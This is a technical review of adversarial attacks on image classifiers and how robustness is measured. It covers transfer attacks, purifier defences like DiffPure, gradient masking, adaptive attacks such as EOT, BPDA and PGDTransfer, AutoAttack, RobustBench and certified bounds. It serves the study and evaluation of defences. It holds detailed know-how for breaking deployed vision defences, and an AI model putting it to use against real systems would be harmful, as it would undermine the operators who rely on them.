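| Defence | Attack | Zhao and colleagues | Wang, Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRP | PGD or I-FGSM | 78.9% | 42.3% |
| NRP | CDTP | 3.9% | 70.8% |
| NRP | LTP | 14.3% | 69.8% |
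| DiffPure | PGD or I-FGSM | 13.1% | 8.7% |
| DiffPure | CDTP | 62.0% | 32.5% |
| DiffPure | LTP | 28.9% | 26.0% |
| HGD | PGD or I-FGSM | 84.5% | 5.9% |
| HGD | CDTP | 99.9% | 94.8% |

In the second benchmark, CDTP beat the simple attack against both NRP and DiffPure. DSVA, another generator in that benchmark, does fit the explanation, with success rates of 15.3% against NRP and 46.9% against DiffPure. The DiffPure results point the same way in both benchmarks, so the claim that smooth patterns get past DiffPure is fairly well supported. The claim that NRP stops them rests mainly on Zhao and colleagues' tests.

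Some attacks are strong against all of these defences. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' tests, OPS succeeded 92.5% of the time against NRP and 88.9% against DiffPure. A defence may work better against certain perturbations, but the same attack can fool both purifiers.

### Which classifier is behind the defence?

Preprocessing and purification defences rely on a separate classifier to label the image. A success rate against "HGD" or "NRP" therefore measures the attack against the purifier and classifier together, and the choice of classifier can affect the rate as much as the choice of purifier.

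Zhao and colleagues list a wide ResNet-152 with HGD and a WideResNet-50-2 with DiffPure, and both networks differ from their ResNet-50 source. They don't name the classifier used with NRP or the three simple filters, but the results suggest that the filters were tested with the ResNet-50 source itself. PGD fooled the unseen DenseNet-121 79.6% of the time and VGG-19 72.7%, but it succeeded 100% of the time through two of the filters, as a white-box attack would. RFA, whose images come from a different, adversarially trained network, succeeded 80.4% and 81.7% of the time through the same two filters, close to its 77.7% on DenseNet-121.

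If that is right, the columns for the simple filters measure whether rounding or resizing removes a perturbation made for the same classifier behind the filter, so they give little information about transfer to an unknown classifier. But a low rate against DiffPure reflects both the purification and the difficulty of fooling an unseen network.

In their benchmark's settings, Wang, Ge and colleagues name the five defences but not the classifiers behind them. The two benchmarks may therefore have tested different systems under the name HGD, which could explain why the success rate was 5.9% in one and 84.5% in the other. Other differences contribute, since the simple attack was also weaker in Wang, Ge and colleagues' tests on ordinary convolutional networks (36.5% on VGG-16, against 72.7% on VGG-19 in the other benchmark). But that is a twofold difference, compared with a 14-fold difference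 for HGD.

A network's architecture alone can protect it as well as some defences do. Zhao and colleagues report that their undefended ViT, treated as a defence, would have ranked about fourth among the nine defences they tested in the laboratory. Attacks on a ViT behind a purifier could therefore have a low success rate even if the purifier did nothing. To isolate the purifier's contribution, researchers need to report success rates for the same classifier with and without it.

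### Attacks built on defended models

If a defended network is sensitive to different pixels from an ordinary one, an attacker might do better with a defended source. Fenaux and colleagues tested this with nine attacks and 181 models. Their defended models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models built to resist adversarial examples. They ranked these models by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and used the worst, the median and the best as sources. They also used undefended sources. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

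The table shows the increase in the targets' average error, in percentage points, when they were attacked with VNI-FGSM rather than not attacked. VNI-FGSM combines momentum with variance tuning. The defended source is the one with median robustness.

| Targets | From undefended sources | From a defended source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 undefended CIFAR-10 models | 79.57 | 23.84 |
| 66 defended CIFAR-10 models | 3.40 | 17.19 |
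| 68 undefended ImageNet models | 33.94 | 10.62 |
| 17 defended ImageNet models | 1.67 | 8.07 |

Against defended targets, the defended source made the attack about five times as effective on both datasets, but it was much worse against undefended targets. Matching the source to the target also helped on average across the nine attacks, though by less. Against defended models, the average increase in error on CIFAR-10 was 2.54 points with an undefended source and 9.00 with a defended one. On ImageNet, it was 1.70 and 4.22. BIA and SSAH did no better from a defended source on ImageNet, but both were weak throughout.

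A benchmark that uses only undefended source models can therefore make defended models look safer than they are and lead researchers to choose the wrong attack. OPS was the strongest attack from undefended sources on defended CIFAR-10 models, adding 4.61 points, but VNI-FGSM from a defended source added 3.73 times as much.

Using an undefended source explains only part of the low rates against defended targets. On CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM from undefended sources added 76 points more to undefended targets than to defended ones. Switching to a defended source for the defended targets closed about 14 points of that gap, or 18%. On ImageNet, it closed 20%. Most of the gap remains even with a defended source, which suggests that defended models really are harder to fool at these budgets.

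The LGV attack keeps training its source model at a high learning rate and uses the resulting models to craft adversarial examples. Starting from the median defended CIFAR-10 model, it added 85.91 points to the success rate against undefended targets but only 6.37 against defended ones. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removes the source's robustness because it is ordinary rather than adversarial, so the attack ends up using something close to an undefended source.

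The robustness of the defended source seems to matter less. Fenaux and colleagues used ten more CIFAR-10 models, one from each tenth of the robustness ranking, as sources for attacks on the other defended models. The correlations between a source's robustness and the attack's success were all between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten sources, correlations of that size could be due to chance, but a moderate relationship is also possible.

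All of these sources came from a leaderboard of strongly defended models, so the result may not extend to sources trained against smaller changes. Zhao and colleagues tried RFA from a source trained against very small changes (an $\ell_2$ length of 0.1) and from one trained against 8/255 in the max norm. The first source had a higher success rate than the second against the undefended VGG-19 (96.7% to 68.7%) but a lower one against the PGD-trained model (24.8% to 62.0%).

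### Should a defender keep the defence secret?

Because attackers benefit from matching their source to the target, Fenaux and colleagues argue that a defender may gain by hiding whether the model has a defence. They treat the choice as a game in which the attacker picks a defended or undefended source and the defender picks a defended or undefended target. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the targets' total error was:

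| Attacker's source | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who announces which model they will use should choose a defended one. The attacker will respond with a defended source, and the error will be 36.41%. A defender who keeps the choice secret can do slightly better by deploying an undefended model 21.5% of the time. Both sources then give the attacker the same expected error, 36.07%.

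Secrecy therefore gains the defender 0.34 points in this case. It helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 points. The gain is small because a sensible attacker expects a defended model and mostly uses a defended source model anyway. Secrecy would help more against attackers who always use undefended source models, as most published benchmarks do.

### Transfer between robust classifiers

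Wang, Zheng and colleagues separated the effect of training from that of architecture. At a budget of 4/255, PGD images from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 2 of 500 images (0.4%). Six attacks designed to transfer did little better, succeeding 0.6% to 2.2% of the time. PGD images from adversarially trained networks of three other architectures fooled the same target 6.8% to 7.4% of the time. White-box PGD on the target succeeded 32.2% of the time.

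So a robust source with a different architecture was far more useful than an ordinary source with the same architecture. But success rates were still low. Over all 12 pairs of different robust classifiers, PGD averaged 5.8%, and OPS, the best transfer attack on ordinary networks in these tests, averaged 5.9%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take the similar rates as evidence that transfer between robust models comes from their shared sensitivity and depends little on the attack's design. The rates could also be similar because OPS's techniques, developed on ordinary networks, don't suit robust ones.

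Adversarial images made on a robust source model don't always do worse against ordinary targets. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, PGD images made on an adversarially trained Swin fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average. Fenaux and colleagues found that defended sources did badly against undefended models on ImageNet, but they used a quarter of that budget.

### Transfer between purifiers

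The same paper tests whether an attack made against one purifier also works against others. It puts eight purifiers, from simple filters and JPEG compression to five diffusion methods, in front of an ordinary ResNet-50. Its attack, PGDTransfer, runs PGD through the ResNet-50 and a ninth purifier together. This purifier is DDIM, a fast diffusion method, limited to three denoising steps so that backpropagation through it fits in memory. Because DDIM's output is random, each of the attack's 40 steps averages the gradient over five runs.

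This table gives results for four of the eight, with a budget of 4/255. The second column is the error on unaltered images. "Plain PGD" attacks the ResNet-50 without accounting for any purifier, and the last two columns show PGDTransfer with DDIM or a simple averaging filter as the source purifier.

| Target purifier | No attack | Plain PGD | Through DDIM | Through the averaging filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
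| Averaging filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% | 100.0% (source) |
| JPEG compression | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 35.8% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% | 7.4% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 13.2% |

Wang, Zheng and colleagues report an average success rate of 80.4% for PGDTransfer through DDIM. That average includes the ResNet-50 with no purifier, where the rate was 87.6%. Over the eight purifiers alone, the average is 79.5%, compared with 16.5% for plain PGD and an error rate of 7.3% without any attack.

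To explain the transfer, they added random noise to each purifier's input and recorded which output pixels changed unpredictably. These sensitive areas overlapped for every pair of purifiers, and the stronger purifiers had fewer of them. A perturbation optimised through a weak filter can rely on areas that a stronger purifier later cleans, which would explain why attacks optimised through the averaging filter transferred so poorly to DiffPure. DDIM leaves fewer sensitive areas, and perturbations that get through it tend to get through the others.

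The most important condition is that every purifier is paired with the same ResNet-50, and the attacker has its parameters. Wang, Zheng and colleagues kept the classifier fixed to isolate the effect of the purifiers. The averaging filter worked less well than DDIM, which, as they argue, shows that sharing the classifier isn't enough for transfer. This result doesn't show that the attack would work without a shared classifier.

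With a different classifier, the attack would have to work on both a network and a purifier it wasn't made for. Transferring to a new network is already hard at this budget, where plain PGD images from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other three undefended classifiers only 2.8% of the time on average. Images made through DDIM might transfer better, but the experiments don't vary the purifier and the classifier together.

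The result is therefore most relevant to an operator who puts a private purifier in front of a classifier that anyone can download. Hiding which purifier they use gives such an operator little protection. An operator with a private classifier can't infer from the 80.4% how often the attack would succeed.

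## When does a low success rate show that a defence works?

Plain PGD almost never fooled a classifier protected by DiffPure, but PGDTransfer fooled it most of the time with the same budget. A low success rate can therefore mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that readers cannot tell which from current leaderboards.

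### An attack gives only an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of images that it labels correctly whatever permitted change an attacker makes:

$$\text{RA}^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon\big]$$

An image on which an attack succeeds can't count towards this share, but one that survives might still fall to another permitted change. So for any attack,

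$$\text{RA}^* \le 1 - \text{ASR}$$

Running more attacks can only lower the estimate. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give a small example in the documentation for *RobustBench*, their leaderboard of robust models, using 50 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255. The network labels 46 of the images correctly before any attack and 29 under PGD. A stronger version of PGD leaves 27, and a second run with a different loss leaves 26. All three results are upper bounds on robust accuracy for these 50 images, and the lowest is the most informative. They are imprecise estimates for other images, because a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. On the leaderboard, the same network has a robust accuracy of 59.53%.

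An attack that takes little compute can show that a defence fails, but not that it works. Scionis and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The first network's robust accuracy was at most 36.0% after 4,000 forward and backward passes per image, while the second's was 66.7% after 12,000. A tester could stop there with the first network, because more computation could only lower its figure. A better attack might still lower the second network's figure.

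### Gradient masking

Some defences make the gradient useless for finding changes that fool the classifier, even though such changes still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients, and developers often cause it unintentionally.

Suppose a network gives three classes raw scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 leaves the highest score highest on every image, so the network's labels don't change. But the probability of the second class falls to about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed loss and its gradient are then zero too. The sign of the gradient is zero at every pixel, so FGSM returns the original image. FGSM's success rate on images like this one falls to zero, although the network is exactly as robust as before.

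According to *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of robustness testing, Athalye and colleagues described this kind of failure in 2018 and broke seven defences from a single machine learning conference. After that, more developers tested their own defences with adaptive attacks before publishing. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these defences still failed against more carefully designed attacks.

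Even adversarial training can mask gradients. TRADES, a popular variant, trains a network with one loss term for accuracy on unaltered images and another for robustness. Talluri reports that TRADES masks gradients under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and weighting of the two terms.

A low white-box success rate is suspect if a transfer or query attack succeeds more often. A white-box attacker can do everything that transfer and query attackers can, so the best white-box attack must be at least as strong. For example, Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran P2FA, an attack designed for transfer, directly on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and fooled it 2.0% of the time, while PGD images made on other robust networks fooled it about 7% of the time. White-box PGD succeeded far more often than either, so the cause was a weak attack rather than gradient masking.

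A tester should also suspect a problem with the attack if one large step beats many small steps on the model that supplies the gradients, or if random noise finds errors that a gradient attack misses. With a budget large enough to turn every picture plain grey, an attack should succeed on nearly all images, so a success rate that levels off far below that also points to a problem.

Testers can also check whether an attack finished its job. If $g$ is the gradient at the altered image, the quantity

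$$\epsilon\|g\|_1 - g \cdot (x^{adv} - x)$$

measures how much more the loss could rise if it were linear there. The first term is the most that any permitted change could add, and the second is what the attack's change already adds. A value well above zero means that the attack stopped too early. A value near zero is less conclusive, because a masked gradient that is zero everywhere also gives zero.

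### Defences that are random or have no usable gradient

A random defence, such as one that adds noise to each image, gives a different gradient every time. Evaluators average the gradient over several runs:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L\big(F(x;\omega_k), y\big)$$

Here $F$ is the whole system, including the defence, and $\omega_k$ stands for the random numbers drawn in run $k$. The method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If one pixel's gradient averages 0.1 but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, a single run gives the right sign about 54% of the time, and an average over 100 runs gives it about 84% of the time. Averaging over 100 runs takes 100 times as much computing per step.

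Randomness also affects how testers should count successes. If a defended model labels an attacked image correctly on 90% of tries, the attack will probably seem to fail in a single test, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Talluri lists too few random draws as a recurring flaw in tests of diffusion purifiers and suggests at least 50. Taking a majority vote over many runs makes repeated tries less useful, but Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues also broke majority-vote versions of diffusion purification.

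Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient. Bit-depth reduction, for instance, rounds pixel values, so a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the output. Evaluators can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real step when computing the model's answer and replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can return its input unchanged, which is close to what rounding does.

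BPDA works badly when the defence changes the image a lot. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that simple filters and JPEG compression return images nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers make structured changes even to unaltered images. In their tests, BPDA combined with EOT fooled a classifier 77.6% of the time when the defence was an averaging filter, 54.2% when it was JPEG compression, and 15.8% when it was the diffusion purifier DiffPure.

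Evaluators can instead compute the gradient through the diffusion model itself. For a purifier with many steps, like DiffPure, this can take too much memory, so many evaluators attack a faster one such as DDIM and hope that the result also holds for the original purifier.

### DiffPure from 2022 to 2026

The purifier DiffPure was introduced in 2022 and tested on ImageNet with a max-norm budget of 4/255. Over the next four years, researchers developed several attacks on purifiers of this kind. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran these attacks on 500 images under the same conditions as PGDTransfer, with DDIM as the source purifier.

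| Attack | Year | How it treats the purifier | Success against DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 4.8% |
| PGD | 2017 | ignores it | 6.0% |
| BPDA with EOT | 2018 | pretends that it returns its input | 15.8% |
| DiffPGD | 2023 | uses DDIM's gradient, without averaging | 49.0% |
| DiffAttack | 2023 | adds averaging and a loss on intermediate diffusion steps | 60.0% |
| DiffHammer | 2024 | combines several runs in a different way | 47.2% |
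| DiffBreak | 2025 | averages, with a limit on visible difference | 53.0% |
| PGDTransfer | 2026 | runs PGD through DDIM, with averaging | 63.6% |

On these images, DiffPure's robust accuracy is therefore at most 36.4%, whereas plain PGD alone would have given an estimate of 94.0%. The true figure may be lower, since none of the attacks used DiffPure's own gradients. The table is weaker evidence about which attack is best, because DiffBreak limits a measure of visible difference instead of the largest pixel change, and an attack designed for direct access to a purifier may be weakened more than the others when it has to go through DDIM.

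Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found that the robustness of diffusion purification in general collapsed once they computed gradients correctly and sampled enough randomness, and that the DiffHammer paper independently confirmed this.

Newer purifiers have the same problem. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests, plain PGD succeeded 5.0% of the time against ContrastDiff (2024) and 6.0% against DCDefense (2025). PGDTransfer raised these rates to 58.0% and 69.6%. It succeeded even more often against SSNI, which had the lowest clean error of the three. A tester who looked only at clean images and plain PGD might well have chosen SSNI, the weakest of them.

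Zhao and colleagues ran transfer attacks against DiffPure with a budget of 16/255, four times the budget in DiffPure's original ImageNet tests. The high success rates show that DiffPure is weak against larger changes, but they don't contradict a claim made at 4/255, as the adaptive tests at that budget do.

### AutoAttack

Designing an attack for every defence takes a lot of work, and some teams may do it better than others. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as still the standard tool.

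Its first part, APGD-CE, is a version of PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. It adjusts its own step size, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best image so far. The second part, APGD-DLR, uses the same procedure with a loss called the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the raw score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the scores 5, 3 and 1 in the earlier example, the loss is $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$. Multiplying every score by 100 gives $-200/400$, the same value, so a defence can't change this loss by scaling up its scores.

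FAB, the third part, looks for the smallest change that alters the label and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. The last part, Square, is a query attack that uses no gradients, which gives AutoAttack some protection against masked gradients. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of attacks without access to the model's parameters, describes how Square starts with thin vertical stripes of noise, then repeatedly tries coloured squares at random positions and keeps each one that reduces the correct class's lead.

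AutoAttack runs these attacks in sequence and counts an image as robust only if all four fail, so it measures the per-image worst case. Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still gets right, which makes AutoAttack faster on weak models. Scionis and colleagues measured about 190 passes per image for a CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy and nearly 6,700 for one with 67.8%.

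When Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published defences, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, according to Talluri, and often by more than 10 points. A 2020 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard has examples from CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
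| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% |
| Manifold regularisation | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| ClusTR | 91.03% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |

ClusTR and Jacobian regularisation were barely better than no defence. The adversarial training figure is close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 under twenty steps of PGD. Adversarial training has held up much better than most defences because it made the damaging changes themselves rarer.

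AutoAttack's result is also only an upper bound on robust accuracy. In five rows of the 2020 table, the leaderboard shows a paper's own figure because the paper's attack beat AutoAttack, though never by more than 0.06 points. Scionis and colleagues tested new sets of attacks on 13 models they hadn't used to build them. With a max-norm budget, AutoAttack was still ahead by 0.2 points on average. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the new attacks found a robust accuracy 1.5 points lower on average, and for one ImageNet model they lowered it from 20.3% to 15.5%. Talluri also describes an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences by correcting for one part of the loss outweighing another. AutoAttack's max-norm figures for adversarially trained models are probably close to what today's gradient attacks can find, but its $\ell_2$ figures seem less tight.

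Shortcuts in testing raise the estimate of a classifier's robustness. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results from three of the four attacks on a quarter of the CIFAR test images, and its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's.

### RobustBench's rules and current best results

RobustBench accepts only defences that AutoAttack can test fairly. They must have gradients that are generally non-zero, give the same answer every time for the same image, and classify images without running an optimisation loop. These rules exclude DiffPure, which adds random noise. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break the rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. A low success rate on the leaderboard is therefore more trustworthy than the same rate for an arbitrary defence. Anyone who finds a stronger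 attack on a listed model can submit the result, and the leaderboard aims to show each model's lowest known robust accuracy.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, ranks the following two models first. The figures are from RobustBench's documentation.

| Dataset and budget | Best model | Unaltered images | Under attack | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% |
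| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L (Xu and colleagues, first posted in 2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% | 24% |

The best CIFAR-10 result has risen by about eight points since 2020, when it was 65.87%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models and 30 ImageNet models in these two categories, and none of the CIFAR-10 models was newer than 2024.

Bunzel ranks a different model, MeanSparse, first on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of 75.28%. RobustBench's documentation lists what appears to be the same model second, at 73.10%. Bunzel describes the higher figure as an AutoAttack result, so a later adaptive attack may have lowered it, but neither source explains the difference.

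These defences also make models less accurate on unaltered images, which the success rate doesn't show. Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with the same or a closely related architecture after ordinary training, and found that the robust models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. An operator who rarely faces attacks might reasonably prefer the ordinary model.

A good result on the leaderboard also applies only to the kind of change it tested. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 model trained against max-norm changes. The model kept 66.5% accuracy with a max-norm budget of 8/255 and 64.2% with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Its accuracy fell to 9.1% with an $\ell_1$ budget (the sum of all the absolute changes) of 12, which is enough to turn 12 pixel values from black to full brightness. A model that does well on the leaderboard can also do badly on natural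 disturbances. One model in RobustBench's documentation has 59.53% robust accuracy on the max-norm leaderboard but labels only 31.1% of pictures with heavy artificial fog correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network.

### Transfer, query and white-box results

Mahmood and Rathbun group attacks that don't use the model's parameters by what the attacker needs instead, such as a source model, the target's scores for every class, or only its final label. By 2021, one attack that used only the label could find adversarial examples with 500 queries or fewer.

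A successful attack in any of these settings proves that the model is vulnerable, but a failed attack is evidence of robustness only to the extent that it would have found a weakness if there had been one. A transfer attack may fail only because the source and target models have different gradients. Query attacks don't depend on a source model or on the target's gradients, so their failure is stronger evidence of robustness, but they may have failed because they ran out of queries.

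Zimmer and Karame (2025) show in *Tuning for Two Adversaries* that one kind of test can be misleading. They trained ordinary ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. They attacked 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using a transfer attack with ten source models and a query attack, Square, with 500 queries per image.

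| Learning rate | Unaltered images | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

Lowering the learning rate halved the robust accuracy under the query attack, but it would have looked like an effective defence to a developer who tested only with transfer attacks. Each result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which is therefore at most 13% at the lowest learning rate. A white-box attack would probably bring the measured accuracy close to zero, as it does for the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench.

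Zimmer and Karame's explanation is that a lower learning rate makes the network less smooth, so its gradient changes more quickly from one image to a nearby one. Images made on smoother source models then transfer badly. But a less smooth network can also fail under a smaller change. They use an earlier result for the $\ell_2$ length of the change an attacker needs:

$$\|\delta\|_2 \ge \frac{c}{\|g\|_2} - \frac{2\kappa c^2}{\|g\|_2^3}$$

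Here $c$ is how much the loss has to rise before the label changes, $g$ is the gradient at the original image and $\kappa$ is the largest curvature of the loss there. If $c = 1$, the gradient has length 2 and the loss has no curvature ($\kappa = 0$), an attacker has to change the image by at least 0.5. If the curvature is 1, the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.25.

They also tuned four training settings together to resist both attacks. The best single network kept 51% accuracy under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. Adversarial training kept about 69% and 68%. This is better evidence of a working defence, partly because two very different attacks gave nearly the same result. A white-box attack could still lower both figures.

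The most convincing evidence from attacks is a white-box attack that takes the defence into account and still has a low success rate after many steps and restarts, but succeeds more often than every transfer and query attack on the same images. Even this evidence depends on the skill of the person who designed the attack.

### Attacks written by AI agents

AI agents could take over some of this work, since a successful attack is easy to check by running the model on the altered images. Talluri summarises a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues that tested whether language-model agents could break published defences. The agent that did best on simplified tasks, in the style of security competitions, succeeded on 75% of them but on only 13% of tasks that used the researchers' original code. Another model reached 54% and 21%. Current agents can probably do better than these 2025 models.

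### Guarantees

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's label for a particular image, so certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. If a method certifies the correct label for 40 of 100 images and the best attack leaves 55 correct, the true robust accuracy on those images is between 40% and 55%. Better attacks or proofs can narrow that range.

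Randomised smoothing is a common way to get certificates for large networks. In its simplest form, if the classifier gives the right label on at least a share $p$ of noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ on a 0-to-1 pixel scale and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64. The developer has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

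The radius is small compared with the budgets in attack benchmarks. A max-norm change of 4/255 in all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture has an $\ell_2$ length of about 6.1. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers changing every value by only about 0.4 grey levels. An image with this certificate may still be safe at 4/255, but the certificate doesn't prove it.

No future attack can overturn a correct certificate, but the software that produces certificates can contain errors. Talluri notes that a test suite called SoundnessBench found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

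## What must be equal when two attacks are compared?

Zhao and colleagues built attack images on Inception v3 and tried them on a ResNet-50. Variance tuning (VT) fooled the ResNet-50 68.62% of the time and DI 65.38%, but VT averaged the gradients of 20 input copies at each step, while DI used only one. When DI also used 20 copies, its success rate rose to 76.46%, almost eight points above VT's.

Many published comparisons resemble the first one. SI, VT and Admix all average over several copies of the image, but their developers compared them with DI and TI running on a single copy. Zhao and colleagues judge only about half of the comparisons in earlier papers to be fair. TI's developers did not compare it directly with DI, although both attacks transform the input image.

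### Input copies

Each random transformation changes the gradient differently, and averaging over several transformed copies of the image cancels part of this variation. All five input-transformation attacks that Zhao and colleagues tested did better with more copies. A new attack that uses more copies than the attack it is compared with therefore has an advantage unrelated to its new idea.

VT is a good example because a little algebra shows how much of it is plain averaging. Let $\bar{g}$ be the average gradient at several randomly disturbed versions of the current image $x$. VT calls the difference between this average and the gradient at $x$ itself the gradient variance, $V$, and adds it to the gradient. In the formula that Wang, Ge and colleagues give,

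$$\nabla_x L(x) + V(x) = \nabla_x L(x) + \big(\bar{g} - \nabla_x L(x)\big) = \bar{g}$$

The gradient at $x$ cancels, and the attack follows the average gradient of the noisy copies. An attacker who adds noise to 20 copies and averages their gradients should do about as well.

Li and colleagues compared VT with a baseline that added random noise to the image and computed the same number of gradients per step, 20. They built similar baselines for IR, which penalises interactions between parts of the perturbation, and for TAIG, which follows an average of gradients along a path to the image. All three baselines reduced the target models' accuracy more than the published attacks did. Li and colleagues concluded that the image transformations and gradient averaging may matter more than the ideas the attacks are known for.

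Every attack can be given the same number of copies, as *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) does for all the input transformations it tests, but the chosen number can still favour one attack. Extra copies add little if they are nearly alike, and they can make the average worse if the transformation distorts the image too much. SI, for example, divides the pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The darkest of five copies has a sixteenth of the original brightness, while the darkest of 20 would have less than a 500,000th, which is effectively black. *Boost Adversarial Transferability by Uniform Scale and Mix Mask Method* (2023) notes that SI can become less effective as the number of scales grows. Zhao and colleagues list a scale range of 0.1 to 1 for SI, which avoids nearly black copies. Results at several copy counts are more informative than results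 at one, because they show where each attack stops improving.

### The disagreement over Admix

Two benchmarks rank Admix in nearly opposite ways. Zhao and colleagues put it last among five input-transformation attacks. In TransferAttack, the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, Admix has a higher average success rate than DI, which they call DIM. Both benchmarks used a ResNet-50 source and a budget of 16/255. The first column of results below averages success rates over Zhao and colleagues' four undefended targets, and the last averages them over TransferAttack's seven undefended targets other than the source.

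| Attack | Zhao and colleagues | TransferAttack, published average | TransferAttack, unseen undefended models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 76.2% | 49.6% | 50.9% |
| VT | 72.7% | 52.7% | 54.6% |
| SI | 67.7% | 47.9% | 48.5% |
| Admix | 62.5% | 56.6% | 61.1% |
| DEM | not tested | 68.1% | 76.4% |

The first thing to check is how many copies of the image each attack uses per step. Zhao and colleagues gave every attack five. Wang, Ge and colleagues leave such settings to their published code. They describe DI as using one resized and padded image at each step and SI and DEM as averaging several, but they don't say how many copies Admix uses. In the original *Admix* design (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021), the attacker picks $m_2$ pictures from other classes, adds each one faintly to the image, scales each mixture in $m_1$ ways, and averages all $m_1 \times m_2$ gradients. Three added pictures and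 five scales, the number of scales Byun (2023) also used, give 15 gradients per step. If Wang, Ge and colleagues' code follows this design, their Admix attack used many more copies than DI.

DEM supports this explanation. It resizes and pads the image as DI does, but averages the gradients of several versions with different resizing factors. Its published average is 18.5 points above DI's and 11.5 above Admix's, so a close relative of DI that also uses several copies beats Admix in this benchmark too. However, DEM's resizing factors also differ from DI's and may be better, which could explain some of the gain.

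The name "Admix" also covers different attacks. Zhao and colleagues ran each attack with only its core idea, which for Admix is mixing in another picture. The published attack also scales the image, and becomes SI if the added picture's weight is zero. Li and colleagues tested a third version, which includes scaling but uses one copy per step. Yuan and colleagues, who studied combinations of transformations, list mixing, scaling, and mixing with scaling as three separate candidates. They found that geometric transformations such as cropping generally worked better than colour-based ones, but that scaling, which is colour-based, was an exception, so removing it from Admix may remove much of the attack's strength.

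TransferAttack also adds momentum to DI, SI and Admix, whereas Zhao and colleagues left momentum out of their main comparison. This difference probably isn't the main cause, because the order of attacks within a family hardly changed when Zhao and colleagues added momentum or DI.

Zhao and colleagues offer another reason for Admix's low rank. They measured how much each transformation changes the network's score for its top class, as a sign of how varied the copies are. DI changed it most, by 0.23, followed by TI (0.0017), SI (0.00039) and VT (0.000091), while Admix lowered it by 0.035. They argue that DI does best because its copies vary most, and that Admix lowers the score because mixing damages the object the network should recognise. But the measure doesn't predict the order of the other attacks. SI changed the score four times as much as VT did, yet VT had the higher success rate on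 all four undefended targets.

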